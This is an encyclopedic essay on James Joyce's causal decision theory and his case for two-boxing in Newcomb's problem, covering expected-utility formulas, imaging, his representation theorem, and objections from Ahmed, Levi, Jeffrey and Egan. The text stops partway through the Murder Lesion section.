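# James Joyce's causal decision theory and his case against one-boxing in Newcomb's problem

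## Newcomb's problem and two kinds of expected utility, 1969 to 1998

James M. Joyce is a philosopher at the University of Michigan who works on decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results of one's acts are uncertain. He is a leading defender of causal decision theory (CDT), which says to choose the act expected to cause the best results. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), says to choose the act whose performance would be the best news. The two theories agree about most choices because, as Joyce notes in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), acts usually indicate good results by causing them. They disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has either filled a box with money or left it empty, depending on what it expected the agent to do. CDT grew out of attempts to solve this problem, and Joyce's book addressed a difficulty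 that three decades of work had left unresolved.

### The problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick asks the reader to imagine that she has enormous confidence in a being's power to predict her choices. The being has often predicted them correctly and, as far as she knows, has never been wrong about them. It has also often been right about other people in the situation she now faces.

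An agent faces two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the second box (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing). Before she chooses, a being predicts her choice and either puts the million in the second box, if it predicts one-boxing, or leaves that box empty, if it predicts two-boxing. She knows all of this. Nozick made both boxes opaque, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) mention in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. Later writers usually make the $1,000 visible, which doesn't affect the argument.

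| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it was. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2014 survey that Spencer cites in his review of *Newcomb's Problem*. About 55% took a side, and about 60% of those favored two-boxing.

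### The value of an act as news

The case for one-boxing comes from the theory of Richard Jeffrey, whose book of 1965 is the standard statement of EDT. Jeffrey evaluates an act A by its evidential expected utility, V:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world S. P(S | A) is the agent's degree of belief in S conditional on her doing A, and u(A, S) is the utility of what she gets if she does A in state S. Newcomb's problem has two states, and the box is full in one and empty in the other. For simplicity, a dollar counts as one unit of utility.

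Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's reliability. Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, works the case for a predictor who is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make:

V(one-boxing) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

One-boxing has a much higher expected value than two-boxing. The two values are equal when the predictor is 50.05% reliable, so one-boxing has the higher value even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss.

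### The dominance argument

Two-boxers compare the two acts within each column of the table. If the million is in the box, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is not, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in either state, so it dominates one-boxing, and an agent should not choose a dominated act.

The dominance principle needs a restriction. In an example from Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. If she is going to pass, she would rather not have studied (utility 5 against 1), and the same is true if she is going to fail (−2 against −8). Not studying therefore dominates. But her chance of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not, so studying has the higher expected utility (0.1 against −0.6). Dominance reasoning gives the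 wrong answer here because whether she passes depends on whether she studies.

The states must therefore be independent of the acts, and this independence could be causal or probabilistic. The contents of Newcomb's box are causally independent of the choice, since nothing the agent does now can add or remove the million, but they are not probabilistically independent of it, since one-boxing is strong evidence that the box is full. Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) about the puzzle objected to the dominance argument because of this probabilistic dependence.

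Two-boxers reply that causal independence is the kind that matters. They have a good argument for this, which imagines a friend who has looked into the opaque box and wants you to end up with as much money as possible. Whether she saw a million dollars or nothing, she wants you to take both boxes. You know what she would advise without hearing from her, and it would be odd to ignore advice that you know is better informed than your own opinion. An agent who follows EDT has to avoid the friend. If the agent learned the contents, he would take both boxes, and he now values that prospect at only $101,000. If someone threatened to show him the contents, he would pay $100,000 to stay ignorant and then one-box, for an expected $800,000.

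Some one-boxers think that a perfectly reliable predictor would make one-boxing the right choice, because the choice would then be between a million and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* rejects this, arguing that even an agent who is certain to get the million by one-boxing would have done better by taking both boxes. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it should matter to such an agent that she would have done better.

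### Expected utility from causal hypotheses

The dominance argument covers only cases in which one act is better whatever the state. A general theory must also weigh acts when neither dominates, and David Lewis gave a way to do this in a 1981 paper, reprinted in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*. He begins with the dependency hypothesis, which is a maximally specific proposition about how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. In his example, Lewis can brush a cat named Bruce, stroke him or leave him alone, and Bruce may purr loudly, purr softly or not purr. One hypothesis is that Bruce stays silent whatever Lewis does. On others, the purring varies with the treatment. With three acts and three possible responses to each, there are 27 hypotheses.

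The agent has no influence over which dependency hypothesis is true. She can therefore weight each one by its plain probability, without conditioning on the act. This gives the causal expected utility, U:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Here K ranges over the dependency hypotheses. Newcomb's problem has four of them. The box may be full whatever the agent does, or empty whatever she does. It may be full if she one-boxes and empty if she two-boxes, or the reverse. She believes that her choice cannot affect the contents, so the last two have probability zero. If p is her probability that the box is full, then:

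U(one-boxing) = 1,000,000p

U(two-boxing) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

The expected utility of two-boxing is exactly 1,000 higher than that of one-boxing for every value of p, so maximizing expected utility leads to the same choice as the dominance argument.

U's recommendation also depends heavily on the agent's causal beliefs. Suppose she assigns probability q to the hypothesis that the box is full if she one-boxes and empty if she two-boxes, and still assigns none to the reverse. One-boxing gains 999,000 under that hypothesis and loses 1,000 under the others, so U favors one-boxing when q exceeds 0.001. Huw Price and Yang Liu, in an essay that Spencer discusses, argue that on a subjectivist conception of causation the one-boxer causes the million to be there, and CDT and EDT then agree. Two-boxers have to insist that causation is objective and that the agent's choice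 has no bearing on it.

Lewis's own objection to V was that it rewards "managing the news". Suppose you can take a small good worth g, and you may suffer a great evil worth −e that you cannot control. Taking the good is a sign that the evil is coming. Lewis shows that V favors declining the good whenever the probability of the evil given that you take the good exceeds its probability given that you decline by more than g/e. Declining does nothing to prevent the evil, and Lewis compares the person who declines to an ostrich. In Newcomb's problem g/e is 0.001, which gives the figure of 50.05%.

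The same pattern can arise without a fantastic predictor. Suppose that smoking is harmless and pleasant, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives smoking a utility of 1 and cancer −10, with a probability of cancer of 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. V is then −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, although abstaining does not prevent cancer. Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defense, which holds that the gene works through a desire the smoker can feel. Once she has noticed the desire, smoking gives her no further evidence about her genes. Lewis accepts that this removes the problem for agents who know their own minds well, but he thinks a theory of choice should also be right for people who do not. That seems reasonable, since they have to make decisions too.

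### Two ways of supposing an act

V and U also correspond to two ways of supposing that one performs an act. To suppose a proposition is to treat it provisionally as true and ask how probable other things then are, either as if one had learned the proposition or as if one were bringing it about. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* illustrates the difference with watches. Learning that I own a Rolex gives me evidence that I am rich, but bringing it about that I own one makes me poorer.

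Conditioning formalizes learning. The agent discards every possibility in which the proposition is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Imaging formalizes bringing something about. The probability of each possible world in which the agent does not perform the act moves to the most similar world in which she does. In *Supposition and Choice*, John Collins pictures probability as mud spread over a table. Conditioning wipes away the mud outside a region, while imaging slides that mud to the nearest point inside it.

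A small calculation makes the difference concrete. Suppose that an agent facing the 90% predictor is undecided and thinks one-boxing and two-boxing equally likely. Her probabilities are:

| | Full | Empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Two-boxing | 0.05 | 0.45 |

To condition on one-boxing, she deletes the lower row and divides the upper row by its total, 0.5. The probability of a full box becomes 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, and V(one-boxing) is 900,000 as before.

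To image on one-boxing, she moves each two-boxing world to the one-boxing world with the same contents. She adds the 0.05 in the lower left to the 0.45 above it, and the 0.45 in the lower right to the 0.05 above it. The probability of a full box is then 0.5, the same as before she supposed anything. Imaging on two-boxing also gives 0.5, so U(one-boxing) is 500,000 and U(two-boxing) is 501,000.

These values of U depend on how likely she thinks each act is. If she were 90% sure that she would two-box, the probability of a full box would be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and U would be 180,000 for one-boxing and 181,000 for two-boxing, while V would not change. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing stays ahead by 1,000 whatever probabilities she gives the two acts. In other problems the ranking can reverse as the agent makes up her mind, which is why Joyce later asked whether an act still looks best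 supposing the agent has decided on it.

The result depends on which worlds count as most similar. If similarity meant keeping the predictor's success or failure fixed, rather than the contents of the box, the 0.45 probability of two-boxing with an empty box, where the prediction is correct, would move to one-boxing with a full box. Imaging on one-boxing would then give a full box a probability of 0.9, as conditioning does. Lewis rules this out by excluding "back-tracking" conditionals, which reason from an act back to a different earlier cause and then forward to a different effect. This exclusion is natural if the question is what the act would bring about, but it will not persuade someone who doubts that this is the right question.

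Imaging derives from Robert Stalnaker's 1968 account of conditionals, on which "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C is true in the nearest world where A is true. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Stalnaker proposed calculating expected utility from the probabilities of such conditionals. Lewis defined imaging in 1976. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed Stalnaker's proposal in print, using V and U for the two kinds of expected utility.

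Their version works only if there is always a fact about what would happen. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, describes a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, then "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false, so each has probability zero. A bet that is sure to lose money then gets a U of zero, the same as doing nothing. Jordan Howard Sobel dealt with this by letting a world's probability spread over several worlds instead of passing to only one, and Joyce adopted that form of the theory. The two versions give the same answer in Newcomb's problem, where no chance process comes between the choice and the money.

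### The missing foundation

By the late 1980s, CDT had several workable formulas, but Joyce thought it lacked an adequate justification for using any of them. Decision theorists usually justify a formula for expected utility with a representation theorem. Such a theorem is a proof that anyone whose beliefs and preferences meet certain conditions (for example, that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C) will choose as if she were maximizing expected utility as the formula defines it. Ethan Bolker had proved one for Jeffrey's theory, and Joyce regarded Bolker's theorem as the standard for all others.

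CDT already had some theorems. Armendt had proved one in 1986 for Brian Skyrms's version, using formal results of Peter Fishburn. It yields a single probability function for each set of preferences, and a utility function that is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. Joyce examined the existing results and judged none fully acceptable.

One problem was that CDT's answer depended on how one described the decision. If one applies Lewis's formula to the states "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, one-boxing comes out at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000, which are the values of V. Lewis's formula gives the causal answer only when the states are dependency hypotheses or something equally detailed, whereas Jeffrey's formula gives the same values under either description. Joyce found this weakness, which he called partition dependence,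 in all the formulations of CDT. It made the theory hard to apply to real decisions, because few people could list every hypothesis about what depends on what, and made a general representation theorem harder to prove.

Joyce thought that causal decision theory gave the right answers but lacked a proper foundation, which evidential decision theory had even though it sometimes gave wrong answers. He set out to give causal decision theory an equally sound foundation by deriving both theories from a single account of expected utility under a supposition.

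## The 1999 book: a common foundation for both theories, and the case against one-boxing

### One formula for both theories

Joyce starts from something the two theories share. Both evaluate an act by supposing that the agent performs it and averaging the utilities of the ways the world might then be. If P(w || A) is the probability of a possible world w on the supposition that she does A, the value of A is:

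Value(A) = Σ P(w || A) × u(w)

Here u(w) is the utility of w, and the sum runs over all possible worlds. The formula gives V(A) when the agent supposes the act by conditioning, and U(A) when the agent supposes it by imaging.

Not every change of probabilities counts as a supposition. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, sets three requirements for supposing a proposition C:

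- P(· || C) obeys the laws of probability.
- P(C || C) = 1, so the agent treats C as certain.
- P(X || C) ≥ P(C & X) for every proposition X. Worlds where C and X are both true already fit the supposition, so they lose no probability.

These requirements leave a lot of freedom. The undecided agent who faces a 90% predictor gives a probability of 0.45 to one-boxing with a full box and 0.05 to one-boxing with an empty one. The third requirement allows the probability of a full box on the supposition of one-boxing to be anything from 0.45 to 0.95. Conditioning makes it 0.9 and imaging makes it 0.5, so both are allowed. Only conditioning preserves the nine-to-one ratio between the two possibilities.

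The general approach also removes partition dependence, so CDT's answer no longer varies with the description of the problem. Lewis's formula gave the wrong answer for the states "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong" because it used their plain probabilities. Joyce has the agent use their probabilities under the supposition that she performs the act. If she images on one-boxing, the box is full with probability 0.5, so the predictor is right with probability 0.5, and U(one-boxing) is 500,000. If she images on two-boxing, the predictor is right only if the box is empty, which also has probability 0.5, so U(two-boxing) is 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,001,000 = 501,000. The states "full" and "empty" gave the same values.

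A state may also leave open things the agent cares about. She then needs an average utility for that state, calculated under the same supposition. Joyce's equation for the value of any proposition X on the supposition of A is:

V(X || A) = Σ [P(w & X || A) / P(X || A)] × u(w)

Joyce's rule is to choose an act A for which V(A || A) is highest. The equation for V is Jeffrey's, but it uses probabilities under a supposition instead of ordinary probabilities. Joyce argues that any theory must take this form if its answers do not depend on how the decision problem is described.

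On this view, the main versions of CDT agree because they calculate the same causal probabilities in different ways. Gibbard and Harper use the probability of the conditional "if she did A, X would be so". This equals the imaged probability of X whenever there is a fact about what would happen. When there is no such fact, the imaged probability lies between the probability that X would happen and the probability that it is false that X would not happen. For the $100 bet on an indeterminate coin, those limits are 0 and 1, so imaging can give heads a probability of 0.5, which correctly makes the bet worth −$99.50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the versions make the same recommendations only when a case meets their background assumptions.

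### The representation theorem

Joyce still had to show that an agent's attitudes could determine the probabilities and utilities in his formula. Bolker's theorem did this for Jeffrey's theory, but only in part. It starts from preferences, and the same preferences usually fit many pairs of probability and utility functions. Suppose that P and u fit an agent's preferences, with utility measured so that a certain truth has utility zero. Then for any number c that keeps 1 + c × u(X) safely above zero for every X, the following pair fits them too:

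P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + c × u(X))

u′(X) = u(X) × (1 + c) / (1 + c × u(X))

An agent faces only two possible outcomes, one good and one bad. She might think them equally likely and give them utilities of 1 and −1. With c = 0.5, the equations turn this into a probability of 0.75 for the good outcome and utilities of 1 and −3. Her preferences are the same on both descriptions, so nobody could tell from them which description is correct.

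Joyce solves this by adding a second input, a ranking of propositions by how confident she is in them, without assuming any numbers. If she is equally confident in the two outcomes, the second description is wrong. The confidence ranking must meet consistency conditions much like those on preferences, and it must also fit her preferences. For example, a patient might welcome the news that she has a cold and think flu and bronchitis equally bad. If "cold or flu" is worse news to her than "cold or bronchitis", she must be more confident that she has flu than that she has bronchitis. Joyce proves that when all the conditions hold, exactly one probability function fits both rankings, together with a utility function that satisfies Jeffrey's equation.

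Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, two founders of decision theory, hoped to derive the laws of probability from conditions on preference alone. Joyce gives up that project. He shows that someone can meet all of Jeffrey's conditions on preference and still have incoherent beliefs, such as being more confident in X than in Y and also more confident in not-X than in not-Y. He also rejects the idea that preferences fix beliefs, since a Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think some events unlikely. Theories like Savage's derive a single probability function from preferences, but only by assuming that agents have preferences about implausible options, such as an act whose outcome is equally good whatever happens. Joyce's theorem instead starts from coherent beliefs, so it gives someone with incoherent beliefs no reason based on her preferences to change them.

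The full theorem extends this result to suppositions. According to Joyce's summary of the book's seventh chapter, *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (1999), its inputs are the agent's probabilities and preferences under a supposition. Under each supposition, these must meet the requirements that Jeffrey's theory places on ordinary probabilities and preferences. The theorem then supports EDT if the agent supposes by conditioning and CDT if she supposes by imaging.

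The theorem gives no reason to prefer U to V. Joyce states that once both theories rest on it, nobody can choose between them on purely formal grounds. The result helps causalists because it removes an advantage that EDT used to have. Joyce thinks Jeffrey was right about belief and desire but applied his theory wrongly to choice. For Joyce, all value is a kind of news value, and the two theories differ only in the perspective from which an agent should assess the news about her acts.

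A 2001 review in the *Philosophical Review* praised Joyce's book for clarifying the foundations of both theories. Isaac Levi, who reviewed it in 2000, had long objected that CDT requires agents to predict their own choices, and Joyce replied in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002). Arif Ahmed, a Cambridge philosopher who defends EDT, objected in a 2014 book that even Joyce's version of CDT needs utilities for extremely detailed propositions. In *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz argues that EDT looks simpler here because Ahmed starts with preferences about what would be good news. If we start with preferences about what would be good if it were true, CDT is easier to state and EDT needs the detailed propositions. Schwarz still grants that EDT is conceptually simpler.

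### News about a fixed past

The case for U has to come from examples and from argument about the purpose of choice. Joyce opens his book with an example about the reader. In it, a "patsy gene" makes its carriers interested in decision theory and easy to swindle. The reader has chosen well so far in life, so the odds are 50 to 1 that she lacks the gene. But everyone who reads as far as page 3 has it, and everyone who stops earlier lacks it. Reading on is enjoyable and does no harm.

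Suppose a life of being swindled has a utility of −100 and the pleasure of reading has a utility of 1. V is −99 for reading on and 0 for stopping. The probability that the reader has the gene is about 0.02 before she decides, so U is about −1 for reading on and −2 for stopping. Joyce calls stopping the auspicious act, because it is a sign of something good, and reading on the efficacious act, because it brings about a small benefit. He argues that stopping would be irrational, because the reader would give up a pleasure merely to get evidence about her genes, which she cannot change. Lewis called this managing the news, and causalists think that one-boxers do the same.

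An evidentialist can accept all these causal claims and still deny that they settle what to do. Joyce asserted in 2000, explicitly without argument, that a reasonable decision rule must take account of what the agent thinks her acts will cause. To supply an argument, Spencer suggests that perhaps rational agents maximize their expectation of an option's actual value, the value that would result if they chose it. Someone in Newcomb's problem knows that the actual value of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, whatever the opaque box contains, so she must also expect it to be higher. This makes the link between causation and rationality less mysterious, but Spencer leaves open whether one can defend a causal account of actual value.

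### Rachel and Irene

A more direct argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up with the money. Joyce answers it with a conversation between Rachel and Irene, who have each faced a version of Newcomb's problem. A psychologist offered each woman $1,000. He had already put $1,000,000 in her bank account if he had predicted that she would refuse, and nothing if he had predicted that she would accept. Rachel took the $1,000, as a two-boxer would. Irene refused it and turned out to be a millionaire.

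Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich. Rachel replies that she is not the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse the $1,000. She knew this about herself and knew that he knew it, so she had good reason to think there was no million in her account. The $1,000 was the most she could get, so she took it.

Irene then asks Rachel whether she wishes she were more like Irene. Joyce has Rachel admit that she does, since it would have been better for her to be the refusing type. Irene takes this as a confession that accepting the money was a mistake. Rachel replies that she envies Irene's options, not her choice. Irene could choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and she took the smaller sum. If Rachel had known about the psychologist before he made his prediction, she might have had a reason to turn herself into a refuser, but that reason is gone by the time he makes the offer.

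In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares reject this separation between an agent's type and her choice. They hold that an agent should treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. If the psychologist's prediction depends on the same function, Rachel cannot ask what to do while holding her type fixed. A causalist will reply that the psychologist has already either deposited the money or not.

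Lewis had given an answer like Rachel's in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). The riches, he wrote, "were reserved for the irrational", and two-boxers never had a choice about having a million. But he did not think one-boxers had to accept this, because no predictor can make an evidentialist expect a large reward for a choice she considers irrational. A predictor might try to do so by announcing that he will leave a million only for people he expects to make the choice with the lower V. If that choice were two-boxing, two-boxers could expect the million, so two-boxing would have the higher V. The same contradiction arises for one-boxing. If the two choices had equal V, he would never leave a million, and two-boxing would be better by $1,000. Lewis concluded that the argument ends in a standoff.

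### Comparing agents fairly

Rachel's defense depends on the claim that she and Irene had different opportunities. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, supports this claim with a case in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Blue-eyed Blue always takes one box and becomes rich, while green-eyed Green always takes both and stays fairly poor. Blue's wealth doesn't show that Blue chooses well, since Blue leaves $1,000 behind every time. Wells argues that one-boxers owe their wealth to a similar advantage.

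The disagreement is about which averages to compare. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, presents it as a conversation between a one-boxer and a two-boxer who face a 90% reliable predictor. The one-boxer can expect a full box 90% of the time in the long run, and the two-boxer 10% of the time. Their average winnings would be:

| | Box full 90% of the time | Box full 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
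| One-boxing | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Two-boxing | $901,000 | $101,000 |

The one-boxer compares the $900,000 she can expect from one-boxing with the $101,000 she can expect from two-boxing. The two-boxer thinks one should compare the choices while holding the contents of the boxes fixed, in which case two-boxing is always $1,000 better.

In a 2018 essay that Spencer discusses, Ahmed agrees that a fair comparison must give agents equal opportunities but disputes the causalist's idea of an opportunity. An agent has a C-opportunity to get a prize if she gets it because of what she does, or if she would have had a real chance of it by acting differently. Something is an E-opportunity for her if her confidence that it will happen depends on what she currently intends to do. Rachel has no C-opportunity to get the million when her account is empty. But while she and Irene deliberate, each becomes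 more confident that she will be a millionaire if she leans toward refusing, and less confident if she leans toward accepting. If the predictor is reliable but not perfect, all agents in Newcomb's problem have the same E-opportunities, and one-boxers are richer on average.

Spencer objects that one can improve people's E-opportunities by deluding them. If poor people cannot become rich, convincing them that hard work will make them rich gives them an E-opportunity but no real one. So equal E-opportunities are not enough for equal opportunity in general. The objection is less damaging in Newcomb's problem, where nobody is deluded and one-boxers do tend to find the million. Spencer's other point, which bears more directly on the problem, is that a person choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 seems to have better opportunities than one choosing between nothing and $1,000, whatever either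 of them believes.

In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz thinks neither side can win this argument without assuming its own theory. He imagines a dinner where the host offers causalists a five-star menu and evidentialists a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causalists eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT, because the two groups do not face the same choice. Schwarz, a two-boxer, says people face the same choice only if everything outside their control is the same. Ahmed says they need only have the same information. Schwarz admits that he has no neutral argument for his own standard, and he finds none for Ahmed's. Joyce's dialogue therefore shows that a two-boxer can consistently explain why she is poorer, but it does not show that one-boxers are wrong.

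### Frankfurt cases

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, tries to make Rachel's defense harder to accept. He uses a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced to show that people can be responsible for acts they could not have avoided. In the example, Black wants Jones to vote for Obama and has put a chip in Jones's brain. The chip detects a pattern that always occurs before Jones decides to vote for McCain. If the pattern appears, Black steps in and makes Jones vote for Obama. In fact it never appears, and Jones votes for Obama on his own. Many philosophers say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

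Ahmed then changes the case so that Black leaves Jones alone but, if the chip detects the pattern, reprograms the voting machine to record a vote for Obama whichever button Jones presses. Jones can now press the McCain button, but he still has no opportunity to vote for McCain. In the final version, the buttons pay money instead of recording votes. The Obama button pays $1,000 and the McCain button pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern, Black adds $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing the McCain button is one-boxing.

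By the earlier reasoning, Jones can press the McCain button, but he has no opportunity to press it without getting the million. So he has an opportunity to get the million. If he presses the other button and gets $1,000, he cannot complain that he never had a chance to get more.

A causalist can answer that the chip has detected nothing by the time Jones chooses, so there would still have been no million if he had pressed the McCain button. Ahmed accepts this for C-opportunities but points out that the same reasoning applies to the original case. Since the chip detected nothing there either, Jones would have voted for McCain if he had chosen to. Causalists who defend two-boxing in this way must therefore reject the usual description of that case. This is a problem only for those who rely on that description in debates about free will.

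Ahmed also doubts that lacking a C-opportunity is a good enough excuse. He cites William MacAskill's case, in which the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million terminally ill children and the visible box holds a stick of gum. Ahmed thinks it is reasonable to blame someone who takes both boxes. Many people will agree, but the causalist can still reply that if the opaque box was empty, leaving the gum would not have saved anyone.

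### A coin toss that favors causalists

Wells tries to settle the dispute with a game in which a fair coin gives everyone the same opportunities. A box contains a check for $6,000 if the coin landed heads and a bill for $4,000 if it landed tails. The player may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying is plainly foolish, and taking the box for free earns $1,000 on average.

Wells then adds a light that the player can look at before she chooses. A predictor has turned it on if the box holds the check and he expects her to take it for free, and off if the box holds the bill and he expects her to pay. Otherwise he has tossed a coin to decide. The player may also spend $2,000 to choose without looking.

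Suppose the predictor is perfect and the player follows EDT. If the light is on and she pays for the box, the predictor expected this, and the light can be on only if the box holds the check, so she is sure to gain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the probability of the check is 2/3, and she can expect about $2,667, so she prefers to pay. If the light is off, she also pays, because paying has an expected value of about −$3,667 and taking the box for free is a certain loss of $4,000. She can foresee that looking at the light would lead her to pay for the box and lose $2,000 on average, so she spends $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000 on average.

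Wells rejects the suggestion that the evidentialist's only problem is that she cannot commit herself in advance to taking the box for free, because the causalist cannot commit herself either and still does better. Ahmed's standard compares people who have the same information when they choose. By that standard, those who pay for the box do better whether the light is on or off. They do worse overall because the light is on for only a quarter of them, compared with three-quarters of those who take the box for free. The evidentialist knows this before she starts, and she spends $2,000 to keep herself from using her own rule.

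## Beliefs about one's own choice, regret and instability, 2002 to 2012

U can depend on what the agent expects to do, so CDT seems to need act probabilities, her degrees of belief that she will perform each act. Levi denied that an agent should have act probabilities while she is still deciding. Joyce replied that CDT does not require her to have them, but that she can have them and that they help explain what a free choice is.

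### Predicting an act while deciding on it

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) uses an argument about bets to defend his slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. Suppose an agent prefers taking the train to driving, and someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she takes the train. She can accept the bet and then take the train, so she should be willing to pay any price up to $10. If that price measures her belief, she is certain that she will take the train. But then driving is no longer a serious possibility for her, so it is not one of her options. The only options left are those her decision theory permits, so the theory never rules anything out. Levi concludes that she should assign no probabilities to her options. He allows that she could have such probabilities if she never used them to calculate expected values, but he thinks they would be useless.

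In his 2002 reply, Joyce agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should do it" is always bad reasoning, and that ordinary bets cannot measure act probabilities. But he thinks this makes the probabilities hard to measure, not incoherent.

Joyce's own account, which draws on the philosopher David Velleman, starts from the fact that some beliefs make themselves true. While the agent deliberates, her confidence that she will decide to take the train rises when the train looks better and falls when it looks worse. When she becomes certain, she has decided, and her decision causes her to take the train. On most subjects, it would be wishful thinking to become more confident of something because it looks better, but here her growing confidence is itself evidence that she will take the train.

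In 2007 Joyce further concluded that a free agent, while deliberating, need not match her beliefs about her own acts to the evidence she already has about them. He called this the evidential autonomy thesis. Someone who has driven to work every day for ten years has excellent evidence that she will drive today, but she may set it aside while choosing. The thesis covers only the choice she is making now, so she cannot ignore evidence about whether she will keep to a diet next month.

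Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that Joyce's quarrel with Levi is largely verbal. Levi uses "prediction" for beliefs that rest on ordinary evidence, and Joyce agrees that a deliberating agent can do without such beliefs. Levi would use "intention" for what Joyce calls a self-fulfilling belief. Liu and Price add that an agent who asks what she is going to do normally answers by considering what she has reason to do, so her belief about her act comes from her deliberation. They therefore think Joyce's thesis that she need not follow the earlier evidence is slightly too weak, since in their view she cannot follow it while she is deliberating.

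They are probably right that little separates the two sides on the nature of choice, but a real question remains about whether act probabilities are of any use to the agent. In 2002 Joyce said that they play no part in justifying an act. These probabilities became more important in his later work on cases where an agent's inclination to do something is evidence about what doing it would cause.

### Jeffrey's two escapes

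Joyce also used his account of choice against Richard Jeffrey, who had tried to make EDT recommend two-boxing without causal notions. As Brian Skyrms explains in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that the act with the highest V is not always the best choice. Jeffrey proposed choosing only ratifiable acts. In his version, an act is ratifiable if it has the highest V on the supposition that one has decided on it.

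To apply this test, an agent facing the 90% predictor supposes that she has decided to one-box, then compares carrying out that decision with taking both boxes by some slip. If the prediction concerns her decision, the opaque box is full with probability 0.9 in either case. V is then 900,000 for one-boxing and 901,000 for two-boxing, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she supposes instead that she has decided to two-box, V is 100,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

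This calculation assumes that a slip would give her no evidence about the contents of the box. If the predictor foresees slips too, then taking both boxes is a sign that the box is empty, whatever she had decided. Two-boxing is then worth only 101,000 even supposing she decided to one-box, which makes one-boxing ratifiable. Joyce argues that valid arguments from ratifiability presuppose CDT. The natural reason for keeping the probability of a full box at 0.9 is the causal one that a slip could not change what is in the box.

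Jeffrey later doubted this solution and argued instead that Newcomb problems are not decisions at all. His draft chapter *Decision* describes them as problems in which you see your acts as mere symptoms of conditions you would promote or prevent if you could. He thought people facing such problems know too much about the correlation between their acts and the state of the world to see themselves as choosing freely.

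Joyce's reply relies on evidential autonomy. By making up her mind, an agent creates new evidence about her act, and this evidence outweighs any statistics about people like her. She can see her choice as free, and as causing her to get the extra $1,000, while still treating it as a sign of what the predictor did. If so, Newcomb's problem is a real decision and EDT gets it wrong. This answers Jeffrey but gives a committed one-boxer no new reason to take both boxes.

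### Murder Lesion

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing has the higher U whatever the agent expects to do. In 1978, Gibbard and Harper described a case where the act with the higher U changes with what the agent expects to do. Death meets a man in Damascus and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow". Death's appointment book lists the city where each person will be, based on reliable predictions. If the man leans toward fleeing to Aleppo, he has evidence that Death will be there, so staying in Damascus looks better, and the reverse holds if he leans toward staying. Neither act is causally ratifiable, because once he decides on one, the other has the higher U.

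Andy Egan made this instability into an objection in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007). In his Murder Lesion case, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. She will benefit if she hits him and suffer badly if she misses. Some people have a brain lesion that makes them more likely to shoot and also makes them miss. Joyce's *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012) uses these numbers:

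| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Mary's initial probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Utility of shooting | −30 | 10 |
| Utility of refraining | 0 | 0 |
| Probability that she shoots | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Her initial expected utilities are:

U(shoot) = 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

U(refrain) = 0

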